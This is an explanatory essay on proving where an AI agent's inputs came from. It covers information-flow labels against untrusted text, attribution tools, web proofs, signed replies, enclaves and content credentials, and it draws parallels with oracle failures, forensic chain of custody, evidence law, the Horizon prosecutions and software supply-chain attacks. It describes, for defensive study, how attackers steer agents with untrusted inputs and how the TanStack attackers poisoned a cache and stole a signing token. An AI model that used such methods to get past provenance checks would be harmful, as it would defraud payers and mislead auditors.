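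Fides can even let untrusted text affect an important action if the second model can answer only yes or no. The reasoning is that an attacker can't fit a malicious instruction into a one-word answer. But the answer can still be false. If the question is "Does this email confirm that the goods arrived?", a wrong "yes" is enough to release a payment.

### Which inputs did the model use?

Treating every input as an influence is safe, but it spreads labels to data that the model never used, until nearly everything is marked untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion and notes that it defeats the purpose of labels. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) calls for principled rules on when a system can safely relax a label.

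Relaxing a label safely requires knowing what data the model used, which is difficult because a model mixes everything in its context. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in programs that insert several pieces of data into a prompt. In calls taken from 2,103 groups of related open-source projects, 12% to 14% of the inserted pieces had no visible effect on the output.

Most current models move information between words through attention, which gives each earlier word a weight. Xu and colleagues proved that a small change to an input can affect the output only through attention. But attention is hard to interpret, since further results show that a model can give an input a lot of attention without using it, and that an input with very little attention can still determine the output.

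Removing an input to see whether the output changes can fail when several sources repeat the same claim. Suppose the prompt about Alder Metals contains a magazine article and a news story, both copied from the press release. Removing either one changes nothing because the other is still there, so someone who tests one source at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Xu and colleagues found that such tests scored between 54 and 69 on duplicated content, on a scale where 50 is guesswork and 100 is perfect. Their tool, Sightline, scored at least 99. Anyone who reruns an agent to test what it relied on should remove all copies of a claim together.

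Sightline learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate real use. When set to miss at most 1% of real influences, it missed about 1% and removed 44% to 66% of the false ones. In a test with an agent, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels and let no attack through. It needs access to a model's internals, but an open model can stand in for a closed one with about the same accuracy.

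The 1% figure is an average, and it holds only if new calls resemble those used to set the threshold. An attacker has a strong incentive to write inputs that make the calls differ. Even without an attacker, a missing link in Sightline's output is strong evidence, but not proof, that an input had no influence.

### "Trusted" and "true"

Even with a perfect record of what influenced the data, readers could still misunderstand the labels. In information-flow control, "trusted" describes who could have written or altered the data, not whether the data is right.

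| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusted** | the company's database has the correct account number | a clerk mistyped a digit in the database |
| **Untrusted** | the supplier emails its real new account number | a criminal emails a forged notice |

The genuine notice and the forged one get the same label because both arrive from outside. The label gives the company a reason to check the number but doesn't show whether the number is right. The mistyped number is more dangerous in one respect, because the harness will let the agent pay it without asking anyone. Kolluri and colleagues also acknowledge that labels don't protect against a model misreading a correct source or making something up.

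Wang and Wu (2026), in *PAGR*, describe a stricter design for retrieving documents. It sorts statements into three groups: those that an admitted source makes directly, those that follow from them by fixed rules, and hypotheses. Each derived statement carries a certificate that a program can check. A language model can't move a hypothesis into either of the other groups, however confident it is.

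Wang and Wu prove that every certified statement is true if the admitted sources are correct and the rules are valid. They stress that admitting a source does not establish that it is correct, and that by "ground truth" they mean only what their evidence procedure and rules have certified. If the company admitted message 7731 as a source, the statement that supplier 212 uses the account ending 4471 would be certified whether the message was genuine or forged.

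## Can an agent prove what a source told it?

PAGR certifies whatever follows from the sources a company admits, so it matters whether the agent's records of those sources are accurate. Suppose that before paying the £48,000, the purchasing agent saves a copy of a page on the supplier's website that lists the account ending 4471. After the money disappears, the supplier insists that the page has only ever shown its old account, which ends 3056. The saved copy can't settle the dispute, because the agent's company could have typed the new number into it.

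### Why a saved page proves nothing to anyone else

Most websites use TLS, the encryption protocol behind addresses that start with "https". In outline, it works like this:

1. The server presents a certificate, in which a recognised authority vouches that a certain key belongs to that domain name, and proves that it holds the key.
2. The server and the client, which here is the agent's harness, agree on a secret key for the session.
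3. The server sends the page with a checksum computed from the text and the session key. The client recomputes the checksum and compares.

Matching checksums prove to the client that the server sent the text, because only the two of them have the session key and the client didn't write the text. They don't prove this to anyone else because, as TLSNotary's *FAQ* explains, the client can alter the text and compute a new checksum with the same key. The checksums below are invented.

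| | Text | Checksum | Valid under the session key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page the server sent | account ends 3056 | 7af2 | yes |
| Copy the client edited | account ends 4471 | c91d | yes |

A digital signature on the page would prevent this, but TLS doesn't provide one. Adding the page to a hash-chained log doesn't help either, because the company could have edited the page first. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) compares such a copy to a screenshot and points out that nobody can repair it later. To convince an outsider, the client needs a witness who takes part in the session.

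### Web proofs

A web proof adds that witness, called a notary. *VET Your Agent* builds on TLSNotary, open-source software from a research lab of the Ethereum Foundation, whose alpha release came in June 2014 according to TLSNotary (2025). For the supplier's page, the process would be:

1. The harness connects to the supplier's server, and the notary joins the session. The two handle the encryption together through secure multi-party computation, a technique in which each party contributes secret data without revealing it to the other. Neither can complete the session alone, so the harness can't forge a checksum.
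2. The server sends the page as it would to any visitor, with no new software. Only the harness can read the text.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the exchange, which is a short value that fixes the content without revealing it.
4. The harness discloses whichever parts it chooses. It can show the line with the account number and hide its password, and a cryptographic proof shows that the visible text matches the commitment.
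5. An auditor checks the notary's signature, the server's certificate and the disclosed text.

*VET Your Agent* extends this to the services an agent calls, including the model itself. A published document lists the agent's model, its tools, the notary's key and the fixed procedures for turning requests and replies into text. The auditor checks each proof against this document, so the company hosting the agent can't invent a tool result or rewrite the model's reply. The researchers built VeriTrade, a trading agent that asks Claude Haiku 4.5 what to trade and submits a proof with each decision. Each decision took 5.8 seconds on average.

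Web proofs slow an agent down, and the slowdown grows with the conversation because the harness resends the whole conversation with each message. The first message took about 15% to 80% longer than a direct call, and the 32nd took roughly two to eight times as long. The public notary the researchers tried accepted at most 16 kilobytes of incoming data per session, so a long web page wouldn't fit.

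#### Who has to be honest

A notary who colludes with the client can make up an entire session, and an outsider can't tell. Someone who witnesses the session directly doesn't have to trust anyone else about it, but an auditor who arrives months later has to trust the notary. If the purchasing company ran its own notary, the supplier would have little reason to accept the proof. TLSNotary suggests requiring signatures from several independent notaries, so that a cheat would have to corrupt more than one. Another option is to run the notary in secure hardware, which added about 12% to the length of 32-message sessions in the VET experiments.

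The server has to be reliable too. *VET Your Agent* assumes that every outside service works as specified. The certificate also identifies only a domain name, not the business behind it. A criminal who registers a misspelled version of the supplier's domain could obtain a certificate for it, and a web proof of the criminal's page would be valid.

Even if the notary and server are honest, the client can mislead by choosing what to reveal. It could disclose the line with the account number and hide the line above it, "Accounts no longer in use". TLSNotary's FAQ therefore lists the validity of any redactions among the things a verifier must trust. The VET proofs also don't guarantee freshness, so the host could submit an old proof as new, or fetch a page ten times and submit only the result it prefers. The VET paper suggests adding trusted timestamps, which would expose an old proof but would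 not reveal the nine results the host withheld.

#### Faster modes and current status

TLSNotary now offers a faster mode in which the notary relays the encrypted traffic and checks a proof afterwards. TLSNotary's *Proxy Mode* warns that an attacker can fool the notary by diverting its connection to an impostor server. Neither mode suits an agent that reaches its tools through a routing service, which builds requests on the agent's behalf. *TrustedARI* (2026) proposes a design for that case and reports that existing notary methods would expose private text to the router, fail to combine the parts of a query, or require proofs that take too much computation to be practical.

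TLSNotary released its first beta on 14 November 2026. The project reports real-world deployments but is still working toward general availability. TLSNotary's *Introduction* gives TLS 1.2 as the supported version, and PSE's roadmap, *TLSNotary*, lists work on the newer TLS 1.3 as paused. An agent therefore can't yet use TLSNotary with a server that accepts only TLS 1.3.

### Signed replies and signed edits

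Nobody would need a notary if servers signed their own replies. The 2024 specification HTTP Message Signatures lets a server sign chosen parts of a reply. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a more specialised scheme for language model services. The service computes one hash from the request and another from the reply, then signs the two together. Anyone who has both texts can confirm that the service gave that reply to that request. The client can also include a nonce, a random single-use value that helps expose a replayed reply.

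Many companies place a gateway between their software and the model to add instructions or remove sensitive text. An ordinary signature on the whole reply would fail after such an edit. Under AEX, each trusted gateway signs a receipt that links the hash before its edit to the hash after it. Suppose an agent asks a model service to summarise a supplier's file, and a gateway removes a phone number from the reply. With invented hashes, the chain would be:

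| Signer | Hash before | Hash after |
|---|---|---|
| Model service | none | a1f0 |
| Gateway | a1f0 | 77cd |

The client computes 77cd from the text it received and follows the receipts back to the service's original reply, though it may never see that reply. Guan acknowledges that the chain doesn't show whether an edit was correct or reasonable, so a trusted gateway that replaced an account number would still produce a valid chain.

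According to Guan, AEX does not prove that the "response is factually true," which version of the model produced it, or whether the service used hidden instructions or private documents.

Guan built a prototype and ran it on one machine with a simulated model. It passed all 60 automated tests, and checking a reply took between about 0.5 and 1.5 milliseconds. That is far less time than a web proof takes, but each service has to adopt AEX, whereas web proofs work with existing servers. Guan reports no production use and no independent implementation.

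### Hardware attestation

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, runs a program in isolation, so even the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read or change its memory. The hardware computes a hash, called a measurement, of the loaded program and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip maker or cloud provider. A program in an enclave can fetch the supplier's page and sign what it received. In the VET tests, this took about 1% to 20% longer than a direct call. The enclave handles the data unencrypted, so *VET Your Agent* recommends the method for public information such as market prices, and VeriTrade uses it for that.

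Peer, a service for exchanging ordinary money and cryptocurrency, has moved its payment checks from web proofs to Amazon's Nitro enclaves. By its own account, the time per check fell from about thirty seconds to under one. TLSNotary's *Where does your trust live?* (2026), which openly argues for the rival method, concedes that the new system is harder to cheat. Previously, one compromised operator could have signed for a payment that never happened, whereas a forger would now have to subvert Amazon. TLSNotary objects mainly to the loss of privacy, but it also identifies three gaps in what a user can check:

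- A matching measurement shows that the expected program loaded, not that the program is honest. Establishing that takes published source code and a build that others can reproduce. Peer had promised to publish its code but had not done so by June 2026.
- Someone has to run the check. On a phone, Peer's own app does it, and the user can't see whether the app skipped it.
- Everything depends on Amazon's signing keys and on its word that the host machine can't read the enclave's memory.

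Physical access is another weakness. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, one known attack, TEE.fail, costs $1,000 and takes 15 minutes for someone who can reach the machine. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) describes a vulnerability, rated 7.5 out of 10 for severity, in systems that perform attestation while setting up a TLS connection.

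### Content credentials

Agents also receive photographs and scanned documents. C2PA, an industry coalition, publishes a standard for content credentials, signed records of a file's origin and edits. Some cameras, editing programs and AI image generators now attach them. Guan, citing version 2.3 of the specification from 2025, notes that the standard traces the history of media files but doesn't tie an answer to a request.

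The C2PA specification includes a disclaimer similar to Guan's. Its checks cover only whether a file's recorded history belongs to the file, has the correct form and is free from tampering, not whether that history is good or bad. A camera that photographs a forged bank letter could therefore produce an image with valid credentials.

| Scheme | Who signs | What it proves | What it doesn't prove | Use so far |
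|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web proof | a notary | this domain sent this text in a session the notary joined | that the text is true, current or complete | beta software with some deployments |
| AEX | the service, and each gateway that edits | this reply belongs to this request, after these signed edits | that the reply is true or the edits reasonable | prototype with a simulated model |
| Hardware attestation | the chip maker or cloud provider, for the enclave | a program with this measurement ran in isolation | that the program is honest or its data true | Peer's payment checks |
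| C2PA | whoever makes or edits the file, through a camera or program | this recorded history belongs to this file | that the picture shows what it seems to | some cameras, editors and image generators |

Signatures on software builds work on similar lines and raise the same question about what the signer knew.

### The Compound liquidations

Smart contract developers faced this problem before developers of AI agents did. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that moves money automatically when certain conditions hold. It can't open a website, so it depends on an oracle, a service that supplies facts from outside. The difficulty of getting reliable facts this way is called the oracle problem. The TLSNotary project says its software doesn't solve it. A contract can't take part in a TLS session, so it can only check a notary's signature, not whether the notary is honest. Some projects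 require notaries to deposit money that they lose if they cheat, but even an honest notary can pass on a misleading fact.

Compound is a lending service built on smart contracts. Its borrowers put up collateral worth more than their loans. If the value of a loan exceeds what the collateral allows, other users may repay up to half of the borrowed asset and take some of the collateral at a profit.

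Many borrowers had taken loans in DAI, a cryptocurrency designed to be worth one dollar. In November 2020, DAI briefly rose by about 30% on Coinbase Pro, the exchange that supplied Compound's prices. A hypothetical borrower with $150 of collateral can borrow up to 75% of its value, or $112.50. A loan of 100 DAI is within that limit when DAI is worth $1.00. At $1.30, the debt is $130 and the contract allows the collateral to be liquidated, although the borrower has done nothing and the collateral is worth as much as before.

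The Block's *DAI price increase led to a massive $88 million worth of liquidations* counted $88.4 million of liquidations from blockchain records and rejected a widely reported figure of $103 million. The liquidations affected 124 users, according to BitPush. In the largest liquidation, liquidators repaid 46.2 million DAI and took 49.8 million. *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations* (2021) also attributes that month's jump in Compound's liquidations to an irregular DAI price from its oracle.

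Reports differ on how isolated the price spike was. BeInCrypto blames Coinbase's price and calls the episode an exploit, while BitPush reports that DAI also rose on Uniswap, another exchange. BitPush adds that Compound compared the Coinbase price with a Uniswap average and allowed a difference of up to 20%. A price of $1.30 would pass that check only if the average were at least $1.30 / 1.2, or about $1.08, and an average that high fits BitPush's account better.

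Either way, Coinbase Pro did report the price, so a web proof or a signature from the exchange would have passed verification. "DAI trades at $1.30 on Coinbase Pro" was true, but Compound's contracts treated that price as the value of DAI in general. No attestation of this one source could have exposed the difference, though comparing it with other sources might have.

### The United Airlines article

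In December 2002, the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the parent company of United Airlines had filed for bankruptcy. On Sunday, 7 September 2008, a link to the article appeared among the popular business stories on the website of the *Sun-Sentinel*, a Florida newspaper. The article had no dateline. According to Google's account of the episode, *Update on United Airlines story* (Cohen, 2008), the top of the page showed the current date, so Google News indexed the article as new.

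*The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009) reconstructs the events of the following Monday. The shares had closed at $12.30 on the previous trading day.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:53 | An employee of a financial information company, searching for recent bankruptcies, sends a summary to Bloomberg's service for professionals |
| 10:57 | The share price, recently $11.85, starts to fall sharply |
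| 11:00 | The price reaches $3.00, about 76% below the previous close |
| 11:07 | Nasdaq halts trading |
| 11:16 | Bloomberg reports United's denial |
| 12:30 | Trading resumes near $11.25 |

At the lowest price, the company had lost about $1.2 billion in market value. The shares ended the day at $10.92, still down 11.2%, and took about a week to return to the level the researchers' pricing model predicted.

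Nobody had forged anything. A web proof of the page would have shown the *Sun-Sentinel*'s real domain and the article's real text. A trusted timestamp would have made matters worse by correctly recording that the newspaper served the page in September 2008. The best clue was the share price in the article, which Carvalho and colleagues note was 97 cents when United's shares were trading at around $12. A reader or an agent could have noticed the mismatch by looking up the market price, but checking a signature wouldn't involve that step.

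### What attestation rules out

Attestation is still useful against forged and substituted sources. An audit that Guan cites found 17 unofficial services, appearing in 187 research papers, that claimed to provide well-known language models. Nearly 46% of the endpoints it evaluated failed a test of which model was running. A customer who accepted only replies signed by the official provider could reject such a service, but could not tell if the provider itself used a different version of the model.

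The supplier example can be used to estimate the benefit roughly. In the earlier figures, 200 of every 10,000 notices of new bank details are forged. Suppose the company accepts new details only in a message signed by the supplier's own system, and that 150 of the 200 forgeries come from outside that system (another invented figure). Those 150 fail the check, while the 50 that come from break-ins or dishonest staff pass. If every genuine notice also passes, the probability that an accepted notice is genuine rises from 98% to 9,800 / 9,850, or about 99.5%. The expected loss on a £48,000 payment falls from £960 to about £244, compared with about £21 after a confirming phone call in the earlier example. The benefit would shrink if criminals responded by breaking into more suppliers' systems.

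A signature also gives the injured party someone to hold accountable. If the supplier signed the message containing the false number, it can't plausibly claim that the purchasing company made the number up. It would have to explain how its key came to sign the message.

Accurate records helped in this way after the United Airlines episode, when Google and Tribune, the *Sun-Sentinel*'s owner, blamed each other. Google's timestamps showed that the link was on the newspaper's page more than three minutes before Google News sent its first reader to the article, and Tribune confirmed that order. Cohen still couldn't say why the link had appeared. Nasdaq let the trades stand, so investors who had sold near the bottom got nothing back from the exchange, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tribune, Google trade blame in United Airlines stock fiasco*.

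## What does chain of custody prove, in forensics and in software?

Google and Tribune at least agreed on the order of events. When two sides don't accept each other's records, a court needs a chain of custody, which is a record of who held an item of evidence, in order, and what each did with it. Software engineers have developed a similar practice for code.

### A seized laptop

Suppose the supplier denies sending message 7731, the notice of the new account ending 4471, and police seize the laptop of the clerk whose name is on it. Two widely used documents describe how to handle such a device. NIST SP 800-86 is a 2006 guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and ISO/IEC 27037 is an international standard from 2012. In outline, the procedure is:

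1. The officer notes when and where they found the laptop and seals it in a numbered bag.
2. An examiner connects the disk through a write blocker, a device that lets the examiner read data but not change it, and makes an image, a copy of every bit on the disk, including what is left of deleted files.
3. The examiner computes a hash of the disk and a hash of the image, which should match.
4. The original goes into secure storage, and examiners work only on copies of the image.
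5. Everyone who takes or returns an item signs for it.

The custody record might look like this, with invented hashes:

| Time | Who holds it | What they did | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July, 09:40 | arresting officer | seized and sealed the laptop | none |
| 3 July, 11:20 | police examiner | opened the seal, imaged the disk | 4be9 |
| 3 July, 15:05 | evidence store | received the laptop, resealed | none |
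| 24 July, 10:00 | expert for the defence | received a copy of the image | 4be9 |

ISO/IEC 27037 also requires that others be able to check the work. A process is repeatable if the same method and tools give the same result again, and reproducible if the same method gives the same result with different tools. The defence expert can search the image with other software and should find the same files.

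The hash can reveal changes to the data only from 11:20 onwards. For the 100 minutes before that, the court has the seal and the officer's word, and for the time before the seizure it has neither. Some solid-state drives also reorganise their contents whenever they have power, so a later hash of the original disk may differ even if nobody tampered with it. The image's hash stays the same, which is one reason to make the image early.

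Suppose both examiners find message 7731 in the clerk's sent mail folder. The custody record is good evidence that the message was on the laptop when the police took it. But many mail programs copy sent messages from the server to every device on the account, so a notice that a criminal sent from another country would turn up in the same folder. Careful handling of the laptop can't help the examiners tell the two cases apart, but the server's login records might, if anyone kept them.

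### Authenticity and truth in American law

US federal courts have separate rules for whether an item is genuine and whether a statement in it can serve as proof of what it asserts.

Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence covers authenticity. The party offering an item has to produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what that party claims. This is a low bar, and a gap in the chain of custody usually affects how much weight the jury gives the item, not whether the jury sees it. Since December 2017, two further rules have let a qualified person certify digital evidence in writing instead of appearing in court:

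- Rule 902(14) covers copies of data, such as the image of the clerk's disk. The usual method is to certify that the hashes match.
- Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic process generated, such as a server's login records. The certificate has to show that the process produces accurate results.

Under the official note to Rule 902(13), certifying a spreadsheet establishes only that it came from the computer, and the other side can still argue that the figures are unreliable.

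The wording about accurate results comes from Rule 901(b)(9), which lets a party authenticate an item by describing the system that produced it. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, discusses the criticism that this wording confuses authentication with reliability. It also notes a warning to the rules committee that abolishing the rule could make simple machine records harder to authenticate.

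The hearsay rule governs whether a party can use a statement made outside the current trial to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts generally don't allow this because nobody can cross-examine the person who made the statement. An important exception lets a company use a business record if someone with knowledge made it at about the time of the event, as a regular part of the business, unless the other side shows that the source or the method was untrustworthy.

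The same email can therefore face different rules depending on what the purchasing company wants to prove with it.

| What the company wants to prove | Is authenticity enough? |
|---|---|
| The agent received this text | yes |
| The agent had a reason to change the account | yes for the text itself, because its truth isn't at issue |
| The supplier really had moved to the account ending 4471 | no, the hearsay rule applies |

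The company's own entry for the £48,000 payment would normally qualify as a business record. The notice generally wouldn't qualify just because the company had filed it, since it was written by an outsider who had no duty to the company to be accurate. Lawyers thus reached a position close to the same-records lemma through different reasoning. They accept a well-kept record as evidence of what the company received, and look for other evidence that what it received was true.

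Machine output fits this scheme badly because a statement counts as hearsay only if a person made it. A thermometer reading isn't hearsay, even when it is wrong. The rule probably doesn't apply to AI output either, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*).

### Proposed Rule 707

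The committee that Furman chairs has tried to fill this gap. Rule 702 requires a human expert's opinion to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods. Furman points out that the rule doesn't clearly apply when a party offers an AI system's conclusion without an expert, for instance through a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program and doesn't know how it works. The proposed Rule 707 would apply the same requirements to such evidence.

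The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Department of Justice opposed, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. In public comments, some lawyers saw no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already offering AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commentators thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

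On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. It prepared a new draft that covers only artificial intelligence, requires advance notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* describes a symposium the committee scheduled for October on whether it needed the rule. In November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project. Rule 707 remains a draft with poor prospects, and the parent committee next meets on 5 January 2027.

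The draft partly addresses premises, because it would require the party offering the evidence to show that it rests on "sufficient facts or data." But it covers only output that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it. An agent's conclusion that a signature is forged might qualify. The four entries in the payment log probably wouldn't, so the ordinary rules on authenticity and business records would apply to them.

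### The Horizon prosecutions

The Horizon cases in the English courts illustrate what can happen when nobody has to show that a computer record is true. Horizon was an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office from 1999. Staff entered each sale and payment, and Horizon calculated how much cash the branch should hold. If the branch held less, Horizon showed a shortfall. The Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmasters who ran the branches, and prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* reports more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015.

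Some of the shortfalls had never existed. One fault, which investigators named after the Scottish village of Dalmellington, froze the screen while a subpostmaster was confirming a delivery of cash. Each time the subpostmaster pressed Enter again, Horizon recorded another delivery, so its accounts showed cash that nobody had delivered. In Dalmellington the discrepancy was £24,000.

#### How the law treated the records

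Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 would have required the prosecution to deal with this possibility. As Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, told the House of Lords in February 2026, a party relying on computer evidence had to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, that it had been working properly at the relevant times, and that any faults had not affected the output (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

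Parliament repealed the section in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, which reviews English law. According to Solicitors Journal, the Post Office had argued for the change. Since then, courts have presumed under common law that a computer worked correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Mason explains in *The presumption that computers are reliable* that the threshold for challenging this presumption is low in principle. If a challenge succeeds, the party relying on the record has to prove that the record is reliable.

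In practice, subpostmasters could say that the computer was wrong but had no way to show it. The evidence they needed was in Fujitsu's fault reports and Horizon's code. *Briefing presumption that computers are reliable* says this challenge is often "insurmountable" when a large institution runs the system.

In December 2019, after a group of subpostmasters sued, Mr Justice Fraser concluded that software errors could have caused the apparent shortfalls, according to *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* on Bentham's Gaze. Hundreds of people the Post Office prosecuted have since had their convictions overturned, according to Computer Weekly. A 2024 Act of Parliament quashed many of these convictions at once.

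A stricter chain of custody would not have helped. The false shortfall was in the accounts before anyone copied or printed them, so a hash taken during copying or printing would have protected a false figure. Horizon is more troubling than the forged notice because nobody had planted anything and the system's operator was also the accuser.

#### Why a mostly reliable system can still be wrong about shortfalls

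Even if a computer is nearly always right, it may be unreasonable to presume that it is right in a prosecution, because prosecutors look only at the branches with shortfalls. Errors are concentrated in those branches, so false cases can outnumber real ones, as they did among Leong's alarms.

Suppose that in one year staff steal from 10 of 10,000 branches, and software faults create false shortfalls in 20 honest branches. The theft and fault counts are invented, and the example ignores honest mistakes by staff.

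| | Shortfall shown | No shortfall shown |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | 10 | 0 |
| No theft | 20 | 9,970 |

The system is right about 9,980 of the 10,000 branches, or 99.8%, but 20 of the 30 shortfalls it reports are false, so a court that convicted on a shortfall alone would be wrong two times out of three. That error rate depends on how often the software creates a shortfall compared with how often staff steal, and a court can't learn that ratio from a general presumption that the software is reliable. An auditor who investigates only an agent's most surprising decisions faces the same problem.

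### Where reform of the presumption stands

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on the presumption. The call for evidence closed that April. The government did not introduce a bill on the presumption, so peers tried to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill.

Chakrabarti's first amendment, in February 2026, would have restored section 69. She withdrew it and proposed a more flexible version on 10 March. It would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, nobody reasonably could, or the court was satisfied it was reliable. She withdrew that too, after discussions with the minister, Baroness Levitt. In Parallel Parliament's record of the debate, Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who campaigned for the subpostmasters, said he expected Levitt to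 act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. The bill became law on 29 April, according to Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026).

The rules don't appear to have changed, so courts in England and Wales still start from the presumption that the computer was right. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules, didn't discuss computer evidence at its *Meeting on Friday 20th March, 2026* (2026), ten days after the Lords debate, or at its *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026*. In June it also agreed that its rules can't decide whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The presumption about computers is also common law, so new rules might require earlier disclosure or make challenges easier, but they probably couldn't abolish it.

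The government has mainly objected that almost all criminal cases now involve computer evidence, so a duty to prove each system reliable could delay them all. In a speech that Parallel Parliament also records, Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, instead asked how evidence so pervasive could stay "above the law". Arbuthnot cited a letter from Levitt saying that in France a party must show that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that in Germany systems must pass formal tests before courts rely on their output. He added that criminal justice in those countries had not come to a halt. The March amendment would also have exempted unchallenged evidence, which answers much of the objection about delay.

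The problem extends beyond Horizon. Parallel Parliament quotes Lord Beamish, another campaigner, on Capture, an earlier Post Office system that ran from floppy disks. In March 2026, the first Capture case was on its way to the Court of Appeal. The Post Office was opposing it, and the person convicted had already died.

### One package from source to user

Software also has a chain of custody. Most programs include packages, bundles of code that other people wrote. A user who installs one wants to know that nobody altered it on the way. One example is parcel-quote, a fictional package that calculates postage.

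The framework in-toto, which researchers at New York University developed, records the whole path. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps, who may carry out each one, and which outputs feed into which inputs. Whoever carries out a step signs a record with the hash of what went in and the hash of what came out. With invented hashes, the records for parcel-quote might be:

| Step | Signed by | Hash in | Hash out |
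|---|---|---|---|
| Write and review the code | two maintainers | none | 3d70 |
| Build the package from the code | build service | 3d70 | 88fa |
| Publish it | package registry | 88fa | 88fa |

The user's computer hashes the package it downloads, gets 88fa, and follows the records back. If someone had swapped the code between review and build, the build record would start from a different hash than the reviewed code's 3d70, such as 51c2, and the check would fail. The build step legitimately changes the hash because it turns readable code into a finished package. For that step, the user has to trust the build service's record that 3d70 produces 88fa.

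SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far that trust is justified. At build level 1, a record of the build exists, but anyone might have written it. At level 2, a hosted build service produces and signs the record. At level 3, the service also isolates each build, so one build can't tamper with another or reach the signing key. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) describes the move from level 2 to level 3 as a shift in trust from each developer to the build platform.

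#### A public log of signatures

Long-lived signing keys are easy to lose or steal. With Sigstore, a free signing service, the build service instead presents a token that proves its identity, receives a certificate that lasts about ten minutes, signs the package's record, and enters the signature in a public log.

The log is a hash tree, which is faster to check than the hash chain in the payment example. Take four entries, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, where *h* is the hash function. Sigstore hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, remains:

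root = *h*( *h*( *h*(*a*), *h*(*b*) ), *h*( *h*(*c*), *h*(*d*) ) )

To prove that *c* is in the log, Sigstore supplies *h*(*d*) and the combined hash of *a* and *b*. The user hashes *c*, combines it with *h*(*d*), combines the result with the other value, and compares the outcome with the published root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of about a million entries needs a proof of 20 hashes.

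The log doesn't check whether a package is malicious, but it makes every signature public. If a thief signs a package as parcel-quote, a maintainer who watches the log can notice a release that the project never made.

A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, extends this idea beyond packages with a design called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). Someone signs a statement about a product, such as "this version passed our security review", and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks that the statement meets its registration policy, adds it to an append-only log and returns a receipt that anyone can verify. A dishonest reviewer can still register a false statement, but the design makes that statement hard to deny or withdraw quietly, much as the supplier's signature on a false account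 number would.

#### Building it twice

Reproducible builds remove the need to trust the build service. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same code, tools and instructions gets the same package, bit for bit. Developers must first remove the differences that ordinary builds introduce, such as the current time, the order of files and the name of the builder's folder. Anyone can then rebuild parcel-quote from 3d70 and check whether the result is 88fa.

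If the two packages don't match, something differed between the builds. A match shows that the package is faithful to its source, unless the same attacker corrupted both builders' tools. It doesn't show that the source is harmless, because two honest builders will turn the same malicious code into the same malicious package.

### SolarWinds

Two attacks show how a record can be authentic even when the build behind it was not what the developers intended. The better known was on SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion software monitors computer networks. In early 2020, attackers whom the US government later linked to Russian intelligence installed a program on the company's build system. When a build of Orion started, the program replaced one source file with a version containing a back door, then restored the original when the build finished.

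SolarWinds then signed the result and distributed it from its own website, as it did with every update. Up to 18,000 customers received it between March and June. The attackers later broke into a far smaller number, including several US government departments. The security company FireEye discovered the back door in December, while investigating a break-in on its own network.

Checking the signature would have correctly shown a customer that SolarWinds had signed the file, but not whether the code had been altered before signing. Reviewers who read the stored source code would have found nothing, since the malicious version was there only during the build. Even in-toto records could have looked normal if the build system had hashed the code before the swap. A second build on a separate system would have produced a different file. The plan in in-toto can require two builders to report the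 same output hash, and SolarWinds later moved to building its software in parallel environments.

### Malicious packages with valid provenance

On 11 May 2026 attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a popular set of tools for building websites. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the wave as producing the first malicious packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry, with valid SLSA provenance. SLSA reconstructs the attack as follows:

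1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code, which anyone may do. A badly configured workflow ran the proposed code with the project's own privileges.
2. The code planted malicious files in a cache, a store of components that several of the project's workflows share.
3. The project's genuine release workflow later loaded those files. They read the workflow's identity token from memory and used it to sign and publish the packages.

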